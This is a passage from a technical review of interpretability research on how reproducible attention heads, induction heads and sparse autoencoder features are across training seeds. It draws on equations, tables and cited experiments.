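A similar split would give the head scores a useful baseline. One could keep each attention row's weight on the first token, shuffle the other weights among the remaining positions, and repeat the matching. Any amount by which the real heads score above this baseline can't come from the attention sink on the first token. Bali and colleagues have released the weights of all their runs, so this would require no new training.

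### Weight decay and the size of the query weights

The same doubt affects the paper's most practical finding, that AdamW makes heads more stable. The team suspected that instability was related to weights growing large during training. For each configuration, they correlated the average size of each layer's query matrices with the layer's stability. In all 18 configurations with at least four layers, layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable.

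The correlations range from −0.96 to −0.03, and each uses only as many points as the model has layers. The 2-layer configurations add no information, because a correlation between two points can only be 1 or −1. Still, all 18 results are negative, which is unlikely to be luck.

A possible mechanism is that larger query weights produce larger differences between a head's scores for different tokens, which makes its attention more concentrated. Two concentrated patterns can differ completely because, unlike diffuse ones, they need not overlap. Query size is an imperfect measure of concentration, since doubling a head's query matrix and halving its key matrix leaves the pattern unchanged.

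The team trained a matching set of models with AdamW, which uses weight decay to limit the growth of weights. Attention heads were clearly more stable across seeds in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the attention-only models, but only slightly more stable in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLPs. Perplexity on held-out text, a standard measure of prediction error, was nearly the same with both optimizers. The heads' outputs were smaller with AdamW, as the team expected.

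If the gain is real, developers could make networks easier to compare at almost no cost. However, weight decay also produces more sinks. Gu and colleagues trained 10-layer models of about 60 million parameters with different amounts of it:

| Weight decay | Heads with a first-token sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 37.7% | 3.90 |
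| 2.0 | 6.1% | 4.23 |

Bali and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1, which adds only three percentage points in this table. But the effect of weight decay also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps. The product of all three is roughly 4 for the smaller models in the seed study and 0.4 for Gu and colleagues' runs at the same weight decay. By that rough measure, the smaller models are closest to Gu and colleagues' run at 1.0, which has more than twice as many sink heads as the run without weight decay. AdamW could therefore have raised the stability score partly by giving more heads the same sink.

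The GPT-2 small runs with Adam and AdamW differ in learning rate as well as weight decay. The paper's appendix lists a learning rate of 0.00005 for Adam and 0.0001 for AdamW. Gu and colleagues found fewer sinks at smaller learning rates, so the higher rate would also favour more sinks with AdamW. The 2-, 4- and 8-layer models used the same learning rate with both optimizers, so their results are better evidence for an effect of weight decay.

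### What a head writes

Attention patterns don't show what a head copies, so two heads with identical patterns can write unrelated vectors to the residual stream. For this reason, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes each head as made up of two circuits, and its visualization tool shows each head's outputs alongside its attention patterns.

The part of the pattern that dominates the cosine may even matter least. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on the start-of-text marker and 0.1 on an ordinary token. If the vector it copies from the marker is 19.4 times shorter than usual, as for the median head in GPT-2 medium, the marker contributes about 0.9/19.4 ≈ 0.05 and the ordinary token 0.1, in units of a typical vector's length. The ordinary token contributes about twice as much as the marker, yet its attention weight has almost no effect on the cosine.

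Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed heads in 14 pretrained models and found that, on average, they could remove more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark within 1% of the original. The size of a head's output best predicted which heads were inactive, while a rule based on attention to the first token missed many of them. If a head's attention pattern doesn't reliably show whether the head does anything, a match between patterns is weak evidence that two heads do the same thing.

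Bali and colleagues did use outputs in one analysis, computing the distances between each head's outputs on different prompts. They then placed heads from all the configurations on a two-dimensional map, so that heads with similar sets of distances lie close together. The heads grouped by relative depth, regardless of how many layers the model had. This suggests that what a head does depends on how far through the network it is, but heads can be close together on the map without being counterparts.

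### Do unstable heads matter more?

To test whether unstable heads matter, the team zeroed each head of the anchor run in turn and measured the rise in perplexity on the same 100 prompts. Within each layer, they correlated this rise with head stability. They call the correlations "small and somewhat noisy" and give no figures in the text, but report a negative trend over the layers. They conclude that unstable heads matter more in the later layers than in the earlier ones, and that the most critical components may be the hardest to reproduce. In their ICML summary, they are more cautious and describe unstable heads as relatively more important "in some deeper layers".

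The cautious version seems right, because with eight heads in a layer, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.71 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, and few small correlations could meet that threshold. The text is also short, at most 8,000 tokens, so the change in perplexity from removing one head is uncertain too.

Attention sinks alone could also produce a negative correlation between a head's stability and its importance. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed single heads from three models (Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B) and found that in deeper layers, the heads with the strongest first-token sinks mattered least for benchmark accuracy. These heads would also get high stability scores, because any two of them have similar attention patterns. The more useful heads in the same layer would then look less stable, even if each had a close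 functional counterpart in every run. This explanation is untested in the seed study's models, which are much smaller.

### The residual stream

Models trained from different seeds make similar predictions even though their heads differ. Bali and colleagues suggest that the residual stream makes up for the differences. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare the stream after each attention layer across seeds. The stream was more stable than the heads in every architecture, with similar results for both optimizers.

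One would expect some gap like this even if the heads performed exactly the same functions in every seed. By layer 5 the residual stream contains the original token vectors and the outputs of all earlier layers, so the heads of one layer change only part of it.

The two scores are also on different scales. The head score is high only when one head resembles another, whereas CKA can be high even if no individual part has a counterpart. In the two-neuron example, CKA was 1 while the best match between neurons was only 0.71. A CKA of 0.9 for the stream and a cosine of 0.7 for the heads therefore wouldn't show that the stream is more stable. The team gives no baseline for CKA either.

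A fairer comparison would apply one measure to both. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020), which matched individual heads across models, also compares whole layers. It puts the attention weights of all the heads in a layer into one table, with a row for each pair of words and a column for each head, and compares the tables from different models using CKA. If this score also dipped in the middle layers of the seed runs, attention in those layers would differ across seeds. If it stayed high, the layers would contain much the same attention information, divided differently among their heads, as may also be the case for neurons.

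## Do induction heads form in every run, and in the same place?

Bali and colleagues matched whole attention patterns, so two heads could score high just because both attend mostly to the first token. Another approach is to write a test for a specific function and check whether each run has a head that passes. The induction head is the best-studied case. In ordinary transformers with at least two layers and enough repetition in their training text, seed comparisons so far have found induction heads in every run, at about the same point in training. Their location varies much more between runs.

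### The two-step circuit

Suppose a story mentions "Mira Kovac" and later "Mira" again. Call the two tokens A and B, so the text has the form "A B … A". An induction circuit raises the score of B as the next token, using two heads in different layers:

1. At the position of B, a previous-token head attends to the token just before and copies information about A into the residual stream. The stream there now holds B together with a mark for A.
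2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer forms its query from A. The key at B's position contains the mark for A, so the two match. The head attends to B and copies it to the output.

In symbols, let $\mathbf{e}_A$ and $\mathbf{e}_B$ be the token vectors and $\mathbf{T}$ the matrix through which the previous-token head writes its mark. After the first step, the stream at B's position is roughly $\mathbf{e}_B + \mathbf{T}\mathbf{e}_A$. The induction head's attention score from the second A to that position, before normalization, is

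$$\mathbf{e}_A^{\top}\,\mathbf{W}_Q^{\top}\mathbf{W}_K\,(\mathbf{e}_B + \mathbf{T}\mathbf{e}_A)$$

The circuit works if $\mathbf{W}_Q^{\top}\mathbf{W}_K\mathbf{T}$ gives a large value for two copies of the same token and a small value for different tokens. Without the mark $\mathbf{T}\mathbf{e}_A$, the score would be the same whichever token came before B, which is why the circuit needs two layers. $\mathbf{T}$ itself is arbitrary, so another run can write the mark in quite different directions, as long as its induction head reads from them.

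### The induction score

The usual test comes from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, who called it the prefix-matching score. One draws $n$ random tokens, repeats the sequence once, and measures how much attention head $h$ pays, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed its first occurrence:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_h(i,\; i-n+1)$$

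Here $A_h(i, j)$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. Because the tokens are random, a head can't score well by using word pairs memorised in training.

With $n = 50$, a common choice, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all available tokens scores about 0.014. A head that attends only to the first token scores 0, because the target positions run from 2 to $n+1$. The score therefore avoids the two problems that made the pattern-matching results hard to interpret. It describes only attention, so *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) also measured how much each head's output raised the score of the correct token, and the model's accuracy in predicting that token. All the measures jumped at around the same time, with accuracy slightly behind.

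### Whether they form

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form early in training in models of many sizes, provided the model has at least two layers and more than one head per layer. The heads appear during a short window, which the team calls a phase change, when the models also get much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The window didn't coincide with any scheduled change in learning rate or weight decay, and it appeared again when the team trained some small models on a different dataset. These comparisons don't isolate the seed, but models of different sizes can't share their starting weights, so agreement across sizes implies some robustness to initialization.

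Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with two layers and 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, using three seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and context length. All 18 runs have a measured emergence point for induction heads, but at the 95% level this is still compatible with induction heads failing to form in up to 15% of runs.

Two smaller checks gave similar results. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) measures how each head in a small language model reacts to small shifts in the data towards a given pattern. The curves for induction patterns were highly consistent across four seeds. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced their main findings with five initializations of a two-layer network trained on an artificial task.

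In some runs induction heads never form, and in most of the known cases the cause is the training data. Aoyama and colleagues found none in models that read at most 16 tokens at a time. To see why, they built training text from real word-pair statistics, varying how often a token A reappears after an earlier "A B" and how reliably B then follows it again. In a grid of 60 models, lowering either the frequency or the reliability far enough prevented the heads from forming, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. If B followed only 10% of the time, the heads never formed, however often A reappeared.

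The team used additional seeds only for the runs on natural text. In grid cells near the boundary for forming induction heads, small differences in the starting weights could plausibly decide whether they form. Testing this would require several seeds per cell.

*Phase Space Attention* (2026) trains single-layer models of 91 million parameters with a modified attention mechanism meant to remove the need for two layers in induction. Of 27 runs, 14 met the paper's 50% criterion for emergence within 3,000 steps. At four of the mechanism's ten settings, some seeds met the criterion and others didn't. At one of those settings, one seed met it after 650 steps and the other two never did. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with longer training. These models can't contain the standard two-step circuit, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary transformers, but it does show that a model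 capable of induction may learn it only with some seeds.

### When they form

Aoyama and colleagues fitted a three-piece line to each run's best induction score over training and took the first bend as the emergence point. Across 35 models, the number of weight updates $U$ before emergence followed

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 570{,}000$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences per batch and $C$ is the context length in tokens. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986, from models of 50 million parameters to Pythia models of about 7 billion. Model size made no detectable difference.

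In each of the six settings rerun with different seeds, the 95% interval around the mean emergence point was narrow, and the same law fitted the runs from each seed separately. Batch size and context length therefore affect the timing much more than the seed does.

The law is specific to next-token prediction on natural text. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that, on a minimal artificial task, the time to emergence grows with the square of the context length, whereas in the web-text models longer contexts reduce the number of updates before induction heads emerge. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context provides more tokens and more repeated pairs per update, but also makes the right earlier token harder to find. The first effect is stronger in natural text.

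The data also affect timing through competition with memorisation. If "Turing" nearly always follows "Alan" in the training text, a network can store that pair in its weights and needs no induction head to predict it. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, showed that, in a simplified transformer, memorised pairs multiply the learning signal for the induction circuit by about

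$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v$$

where $f_r$ is the share of predictions that involve rare tokens and $f_v$ is the share of the remaining predictions in which the usual continuation is wrong. If both are 0.1, the signal falls to 0.19 of its full strength, and the heads form later. This factor is the same for every seed.

In the Pythia models, the evidence on timing concerns previous-token heads, the first half of the induction circuit. Sean Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* covers nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Trott ran ten English stories through each model at 16 checkpoints and averaged every head's attention to the preceding token. In each run, the strongest head's average rose sharply near step 1,000, about two billion tokens into training. A single curve fitted to all the runs, ignoring size and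 seed, explained 95% of the variance.

Models of the same size trained from different seeds had trajectories that correlated at 0.99 on average. This is limited evidence of consistency across seeds, because models of different sizes also correlated at 0.95, and any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same checkpoint will correlate strongly. Two neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 1,000, so heads that formed 400 steps apart could also appear to form at the same time.

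The law from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads emerge in Pythia at about step 390, before the previous-token attention they depend on becomes strong in Trott's data. The difference may come from the definitions, since a curve first bends well before its steepest part. The fitted law may also be off, since it covers several orders of magnitude and can be wrong by a factor of two for a single family. Running both tests on the same checkpoints would settle it.

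Induction heads likely form abruptly because the network has to learn several parts of the circuit at once. Singh and colleagues trained networks while holding parts of the circuit at their ideal values, and identified three that have to develop together: marking each token with its predecessor, matching the query to the mark, and copying the result to the output. When two were held fixed, the third improved smoothly from the start. The loss dropped suddenly only when the network had to learn more than one. In their toy version, the output depends on a product $abc$. If all three factors start at a small value $\varepsilon$, the gradient on $a$ is proportional to $bc = \varepsilon^2$, so learning is very slow at first. It speeds up as the factors grow, because each one increases the gradients on the others.

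Singh and colleagues also have a result that may explain why induction heads form at a regular time but not in a regular place. Their network had eight heads in its second layer. They trained it eight times from the same initial weights, each time with only one of those heads active. Every head learned the task on its own, but at different times, and the fastest was also the strongest when all eight trained together, which they compare to a race.

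If each head's formation time were drawn independently and uniformly from the same range, the standard deviation of the earliest of eight would be about a third of that for a single head. The first induction head would therefore form at a similar time in every seed, but which head formed first would be arbitrary. This model is incomplete because heads that train together also help one another form. It also predicts earlier emergence in networks with more heads. Trott found a slightly earlier onset of previous-token attention in larger models, but Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of size on induction heads.

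### Where they form

The same circuit can form in many places because any head can pass information to any head in a later layer. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 9,504 such pairs. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so only the layers are worth comparing across seeds.

In Trott's data, the strongest previous-token heads appeared in different layers. Among the nine seeds of Pythia-14M, which has six layers of four heads each, these heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4.

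Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found that heads that help resolve ambiguous words also develop at about the same time across seeds, but not always in the same layer. They used sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", and measured how well the distance between the model's two representations of "lamb" predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. They then looked for heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that disambiguates it. In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, this attention rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and layer 4 in the rest.

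The two results are not independent, because they come from the same nine runs. The disambiguating word in these sentences also always comes immediately before the ambiguous one, so an ordinary previous-token head would attend to it too. When Rivière and Trott inserted a phrase in the main Pythia-14M model, as in "friendly sort of lamb", the strongest head mostly attended to "of", while a second head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". Zeroing the query and key weights of these two heads hurt the model's representations of the ambiguous words more than zeroing those of two other heads in the layer. The attention results are consistent across the nine seeds, but the team ran the ablations and the inserted-phrase test only on the main models, so nobody has shown that the heads play the same causal role in each seed.

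The strongest head still forms at roughly the same depth in every seed, though not always in the same layer. If it were equally likely to form in any of the six layers, the chance of all nine seeds having it in layer 3 or 4 would be about one in 20,000.

Musat and colleagues studied how the starting weights affect where the induction circuit forms. They trained a transformer with three layers and one head per layer to continue repeated pairs of tokens. Three induction circuits are possible, one for each pair of layers. They started all the relevant weights at zero except two. One sets how strongly layer 2 initially matches its query to marks written by layer 1, and the other does the same for layer 3 and marks written by layer 2. They drew these two starting strengths at random for several thousand runs. After training, they measured the loss with only one circuit kept at a time and called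 the circuit with the lowest loss the winner.

| Previous-token head | Induction head | Starting weights that favour this circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Both matching strengths large |
| Layer 1 | Layer 3 | A larger layer 1–2 match, which is not part of this circuit |
| Layer 2 | Layer 3 | A large layer 2–3 match |

The table shows that a circuit's own starting weights only partly determine whether it forms instead of the others. The first circuit also requires a weight it doesn't use to start large. The team thinks this weight strengthens the third circuit, which competes with the second and so makes it easier for the first to form. Near some boundaries between outcomes, a tiny change in the starting weights moves the circuit to different layers.

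Musat and colleagues' setup is far from a language model. They restricted training to seven interpretable quantities and varied only two, so their results don't show how often each circuit would form from ordinary random weights. For language models trained on natural text, the seed comparisons cover when induction heads form but not in which layer. In a two-layer model, like the ones Aoyama and colleagues reseeded, a standard induction head can form only in the second layer. One could fill this gap by computing the induction score for all 24 heads in each Pythia-14M run.

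### What "induction heads are universal" asserts

The four senses of universality that Gurnee and colleagues distinguish give four different claims here.

There is good evidence that every run learns the function of an induction head, which is to continue "A B … A" with B, as long as the network has at least two layers and its training text contains enough reliable repetition.

The algorithmic claim is that every run does so by the two-step procedure. This is probably true of most runs, but there are other ways to do the task. In the artificial task that Singh and colleagues used, each sequence contains two labeled items, then repeats one of them, and the network has to give the repeated item's label. When the whole dataset had only two labels, some networks developed an "anti-induction" head. This head attends to the wrong label, and the network copies both labels from the context and subtracts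 the wrong one. With more labels, this solution did not appear on its own. The results on natural text don't rule out such variants, because a high induction score shows that a standard head exists, not that the network uses no other mechanism.

As a claim about representations, the claim that induction heads recur means that the runs share the information the circuit uses, such as which token came before, though they don't store it in the same directions. Singh and colleagues trained three networks from different seeds, and all three developed previous-token heads. They then went back to the first network's starting weights, swapped in the trained first layer from each network in turn, and trained only the second layer. The second layer learned much faster with the first layer from its own seed than with either of the others. All three first layers do the same job, but each writes the information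 in directions that suit the second layer from its own seed. By analogy with the $\mathbf{T}$ matrix above, rotating the residual stream between the layers might remove the difference, though the team didn't try this.

The implementation claim, that each run has a corresponding individual head, is the weakest of the four. Even the phrase "the induction head" can mislead. In the network that Singh and colleagues studied most closely, all eight heads in the second layer behaved at least somewhat like induction heads. Three previous-token heads fed the eight heads, with no one-to-one pairing. The strongest induction head reached 98% accuracy alone, and the other seven together also reached about 98%, so removing only the strongest barely reduces accuracy.

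Across the five initializations, a head's induction strength predicted how well it could do the task on its own, so this measure helps identify which heads matter in each run. Induction heads may be in different layers in another network, but a researcher can find them with one pass over repeated random tokens.

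## How far do features change when only the sparse autoencoder is reseeded?

Gurnee and colleagues suggested comparing the directions that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find, since most neurons have no close counterpart in another run. But an SAE also starts from random weights, so if SAEs for two networks contain different features, the difference may come from the networks or from the SAEs. To separate the two, several groups have kept one language model fixed and retrained only the SAE. For SAEs with tens of thousands of latents, they typically find that 30 to 75% of latents recur.

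### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes the activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ at one place in the network, such as the residual stream after layer 7, and computes

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $\mathbf{h}$ into a code $\mathbf{z}$ with one entry per latent. There are many more latents than dimensions, for example 16,384 for GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional stream, but the nonlinear function $\sigma$ sets nearly all entries to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the columns of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$, each multiplied by its entry in the code. Each latent therefore has an encoder row, which determines when it is active, and a decoder column, which is the direction it adds.

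Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(\mathbf{z})$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises codes that are not sparse. In a ReLU SAE, $\sigma$ sets negative entries to zero and the penalty is the sum of the remaining entries (an L1 penalty). A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest entries and needs no penalty. The decoder columns have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could double a column, halve its code entry and lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

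This loss has many local minima, so the starting weights affect which dictionary the SAE learns. The order of the latents is arbitrary, as with neurons, so the latents of one SAE have to be matched to those of the other. Both SAEs work in the same activation space, so the cosine between decoder columns is a fair measure of similarity. Chance matches are very rare, because the cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.036, which puts the usual threshold of 0.7 about 19 standard deviations from zero. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries, after which no latent had a match at 0.7.

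### Matching pairs of SAEs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of Pythia-160M's sixth MLP layer. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for every SAE, so only the starting weights differed. They matched latents one-to-one between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, once by decoder columns and once by encoder rows, and counted a pair as shared only if both matchings produced it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

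By this definition, two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. The cosine similarities fell into two clusters, one of closely matched pairs and one of nearly unrelated pairs.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of a match in each SAE, only $0.58^8 \approx 1.3\%$ would have none, so latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The share with no counterpart fell more and more slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero.

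A latent without a counterpart in another SAE can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then tested how well the explanation predicted where the latent was active. Latents that recurred in more SAEs scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well. One of these responds to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. The latent paired with it in another SAE has a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responds to word fragments, often in other languages. A single SAE probably misses many features that people would recognise.

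### The probability that a latent reappears

With more seeds, one can estimate how often each individual latent recurs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7, with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. They chose one SAE as the anchor and computed for each of its latents

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{m=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(\mathbf{e}_i^{(0)}, \mathbf{e}_j^{(m)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

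where $\mathbf{e}_i^{(0)}$ is the decoder column of latent $i$ in the anchor and $\mathbf{e}_j^{(m)}$ is that of latent $j$ in SAE $m$. This reappearance probability is the share of the other SAEs that contain a latent pointing in nearly the same direction. Its mean was about 0.75, so on average 75% of the anchor's latents had a match in any one other SAE. This rule lets several latents share a partner, but Hungarian pairing gave almost the same set of matched latents (the overlap of the two sets was 97.8% of their union).

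The team calls a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. For the mean probability of recurring to be 0.75, the remaining 38% must average about 0.6.

As a control, they repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, so recurrence depends on what the language model learned, not just on how the SAEs were trained. Automatically written explanations could still score well on the untrained network, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a latent is real.

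### What raises and lowers the match rate

The kind of SAE makes a large difference. This table gives Gerasimov and colleagues' results for SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 layer 7. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
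| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Allowing more active latents improves reconstruction but lowers the share of stable latents. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap falls as $k$ rises, probably because a larger $k$ gives the SAE more ways to represent the same activation. Lim and colleagues compared three SAEs at each setting on Pythia-70M. The share of latents with a match in both other SAEs was 64% at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and only 3.4% at $k = 256$. Most latents at $k = 256$ were never active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. A code with 256 active latents is hardly sparse, since the residual stream has only 512 dimensions.

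ReLU SAEs were the most stable in the table but reconstructed the activations less well than the others. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between ReLU SAEs, and they note that earlier studies reporting over 90% agreement on GPT-2 used ReLU and smaller dictionaries. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found instead that TopK and a close variant were the most consistent of seven SAE designs on Pythia-160M. But they tuned each design separately for consistency, so the designs weren't compared at equal sparsity. They also averaged cosines over all latents, including the ReLU SAE's many rarely active ones, which lowered its average.

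Larger dictionaries usually agree less across seeds. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match rate of 93.3% between five seeds for an SAE with 15 latents. For SAEs on a Gemini model, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports 91.8% at 512 latents, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, although $k$ also doubled in the last step. When Gerasimov and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 latents on Pythia-160M, the stable share fell from 51% to 32% at layer 7 but rose from 42% to 63% at layer 4.

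Longer training raises agreement, up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiment, the unstable share fell early in training and then flattened at around 8%, even after 10 billion tokens, while the stable share was still rising slowly. Published SAEs vary widely in training length. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) lists releases for Pythia-70M trained on 2 billion and 8.2 billion tokens, alongside its own SAEs trained on 200 million. Differences in match rates between papers may therefore be partly due to training length.

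Statistics from a single SAE can help predict which of its latents will recur. Song and colleagues found that the average cosine between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the least frequently active to 0.96 for the most frequently active. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular relationship between frequency and recurrence. In Lim and colleagues' study, frequency alone ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining six statistics from a single SAE raised this to 87%.

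The best single predictor of whether a latent recurred was crowding, the average cosine between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary. Latents in crowded regions recurred more, which surprised the team because they had expected isolated directions to be the easiest to find with every seed. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while the median for the second-best match was at most 0.03, which suggests that crowded latents were not simply being matched to a neighbour of their real counterpart.

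### Why 30%, 42% and 75% are compatible

These shares describe different SAEs and use different definitions of a match.

| Study | Network and place | Latents | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP | 131,072 | Pairs that agree in encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP output | 32,768 | Pairs that agree in encoder and decoder | 42% |
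| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder match in one other SAE, on average | 75% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder match in at least 95% of 95 SAEs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 8,192 | Decoder match in both of two other SAEs | 64% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Average cosine of matched pairs | 0.80 |

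The two definitions of a match differ most clearly in the encoder requirement. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.8 and an encoder cosine of 0.6 counts as a match for Gerasimov and colleagues but not for Paulo and Belrose. The pairing rule accounts for almost none of the gap, because both teams tried the alternative and got nearly the same result. The rest of the gap must come from the SAEs, which differ in network, location, dictionary size and amount of training. Converting one percentage into the other requires applying both definitions to the same SAEs, as *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) does for its own.

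The 0.80 figure is an average cosine, not a share of latents. In a comparison of two of Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, 83% of matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58.

### What unstable latents do

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents tend to respond to the spelling of words. A typical explanation of an unstable latent was 'the substring "Tor" at the start of words', while a typical explanation of a stable one was 'the phrase "so as to" and similar constructions'. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations of unstable latents and 11% of the explanations of stable latents.

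They also tested how much each kind of latent matters by masking latents (setting their code entries to zero). They measured the loss in explained variance, and the rise in the language model's prediction error when the masked reconstruction replaced its real activations. Stable latents are active more often (on 0.44% of tokens, against 0.18%), so the team masked four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Masking the unstable latents still did far less damage by both measures.

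The masked unstable latents were active about 1.6 times as often in total, so activation frequency can't explain the gap. Activation size could explain some of it, because stable latents more often have very large activations. But an SAE user who only wants to know what drives the model's predictions can probably ignore the unstable latents without losing much.

Unstable latents also cover largely the same part of the space across seeds, even though the individual latents change. The team took the decoder columns of one SAE's unstable latents and found the $r$ directions that capture most of their variance. These directions captured nearly as much of another SAE's unstable columns as that SAE's own best $r$ directions did.

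This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The unstable columns have an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they spread over) of 450 to 500, which is 0.59 to 0.65 of the full 768, against about 0.80 for stable columns. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of an average direction, so only overlap above that level is informative. Both SAEs also trained on the same activations, which vary more in some directions than in others, and that alone would produce some overlap.

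### Is there a true list of features?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" and not a list of what the model really uses. On this view, there are many good ways to divide the space, and the seed determines which one an SAE finds. They point out that agreement across seeds fell as the SAEs grew, whereas one might expect larger SAEs to converge on the same complete list.

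Gerasimov and colleagues favour a different explanation. The network may have definite features, but some of them may share a subspace that has fewer dimensions than there are features in it. An SAE can then reconstruct that subspace well using any of several sets of directions, and SAEs trained from different seeds learn different sets.

They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs found the 80 general features in nearly every run, but features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The SAEs still recovered the shared subspace much better than chance. SAEs trained with different seeds can therefore disagree about some features even when a true list exists. The team acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show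 that unstable latents in real language models arise this way.

A mismatch between dictionary size and the number of true features can also lower the agreement between seeds. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 true features. The best-matching latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true features, but the average between two SAEs was only 0.77 because their spare latents pointed in different directions. With 80 latents for 800 true features, the averages were 0.75 and 0.60. An SAE that is too small has to leave features out, which might be why Paulo and Belrose found interpretable latents that only one seed learned.

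There is also a theorem about when the dictionary is unique. Song and colleagues adapt it from earlier work on sparse coding. Suppose that no two different codes with at most $k$ active entries produce the same activation. If two such dictionaries of size $F$ both reconstruct the data exactly, they must be identical up to the order and scale of their columns, provided the data include a suitable set of

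$$k\binom{F}{k}^2$$

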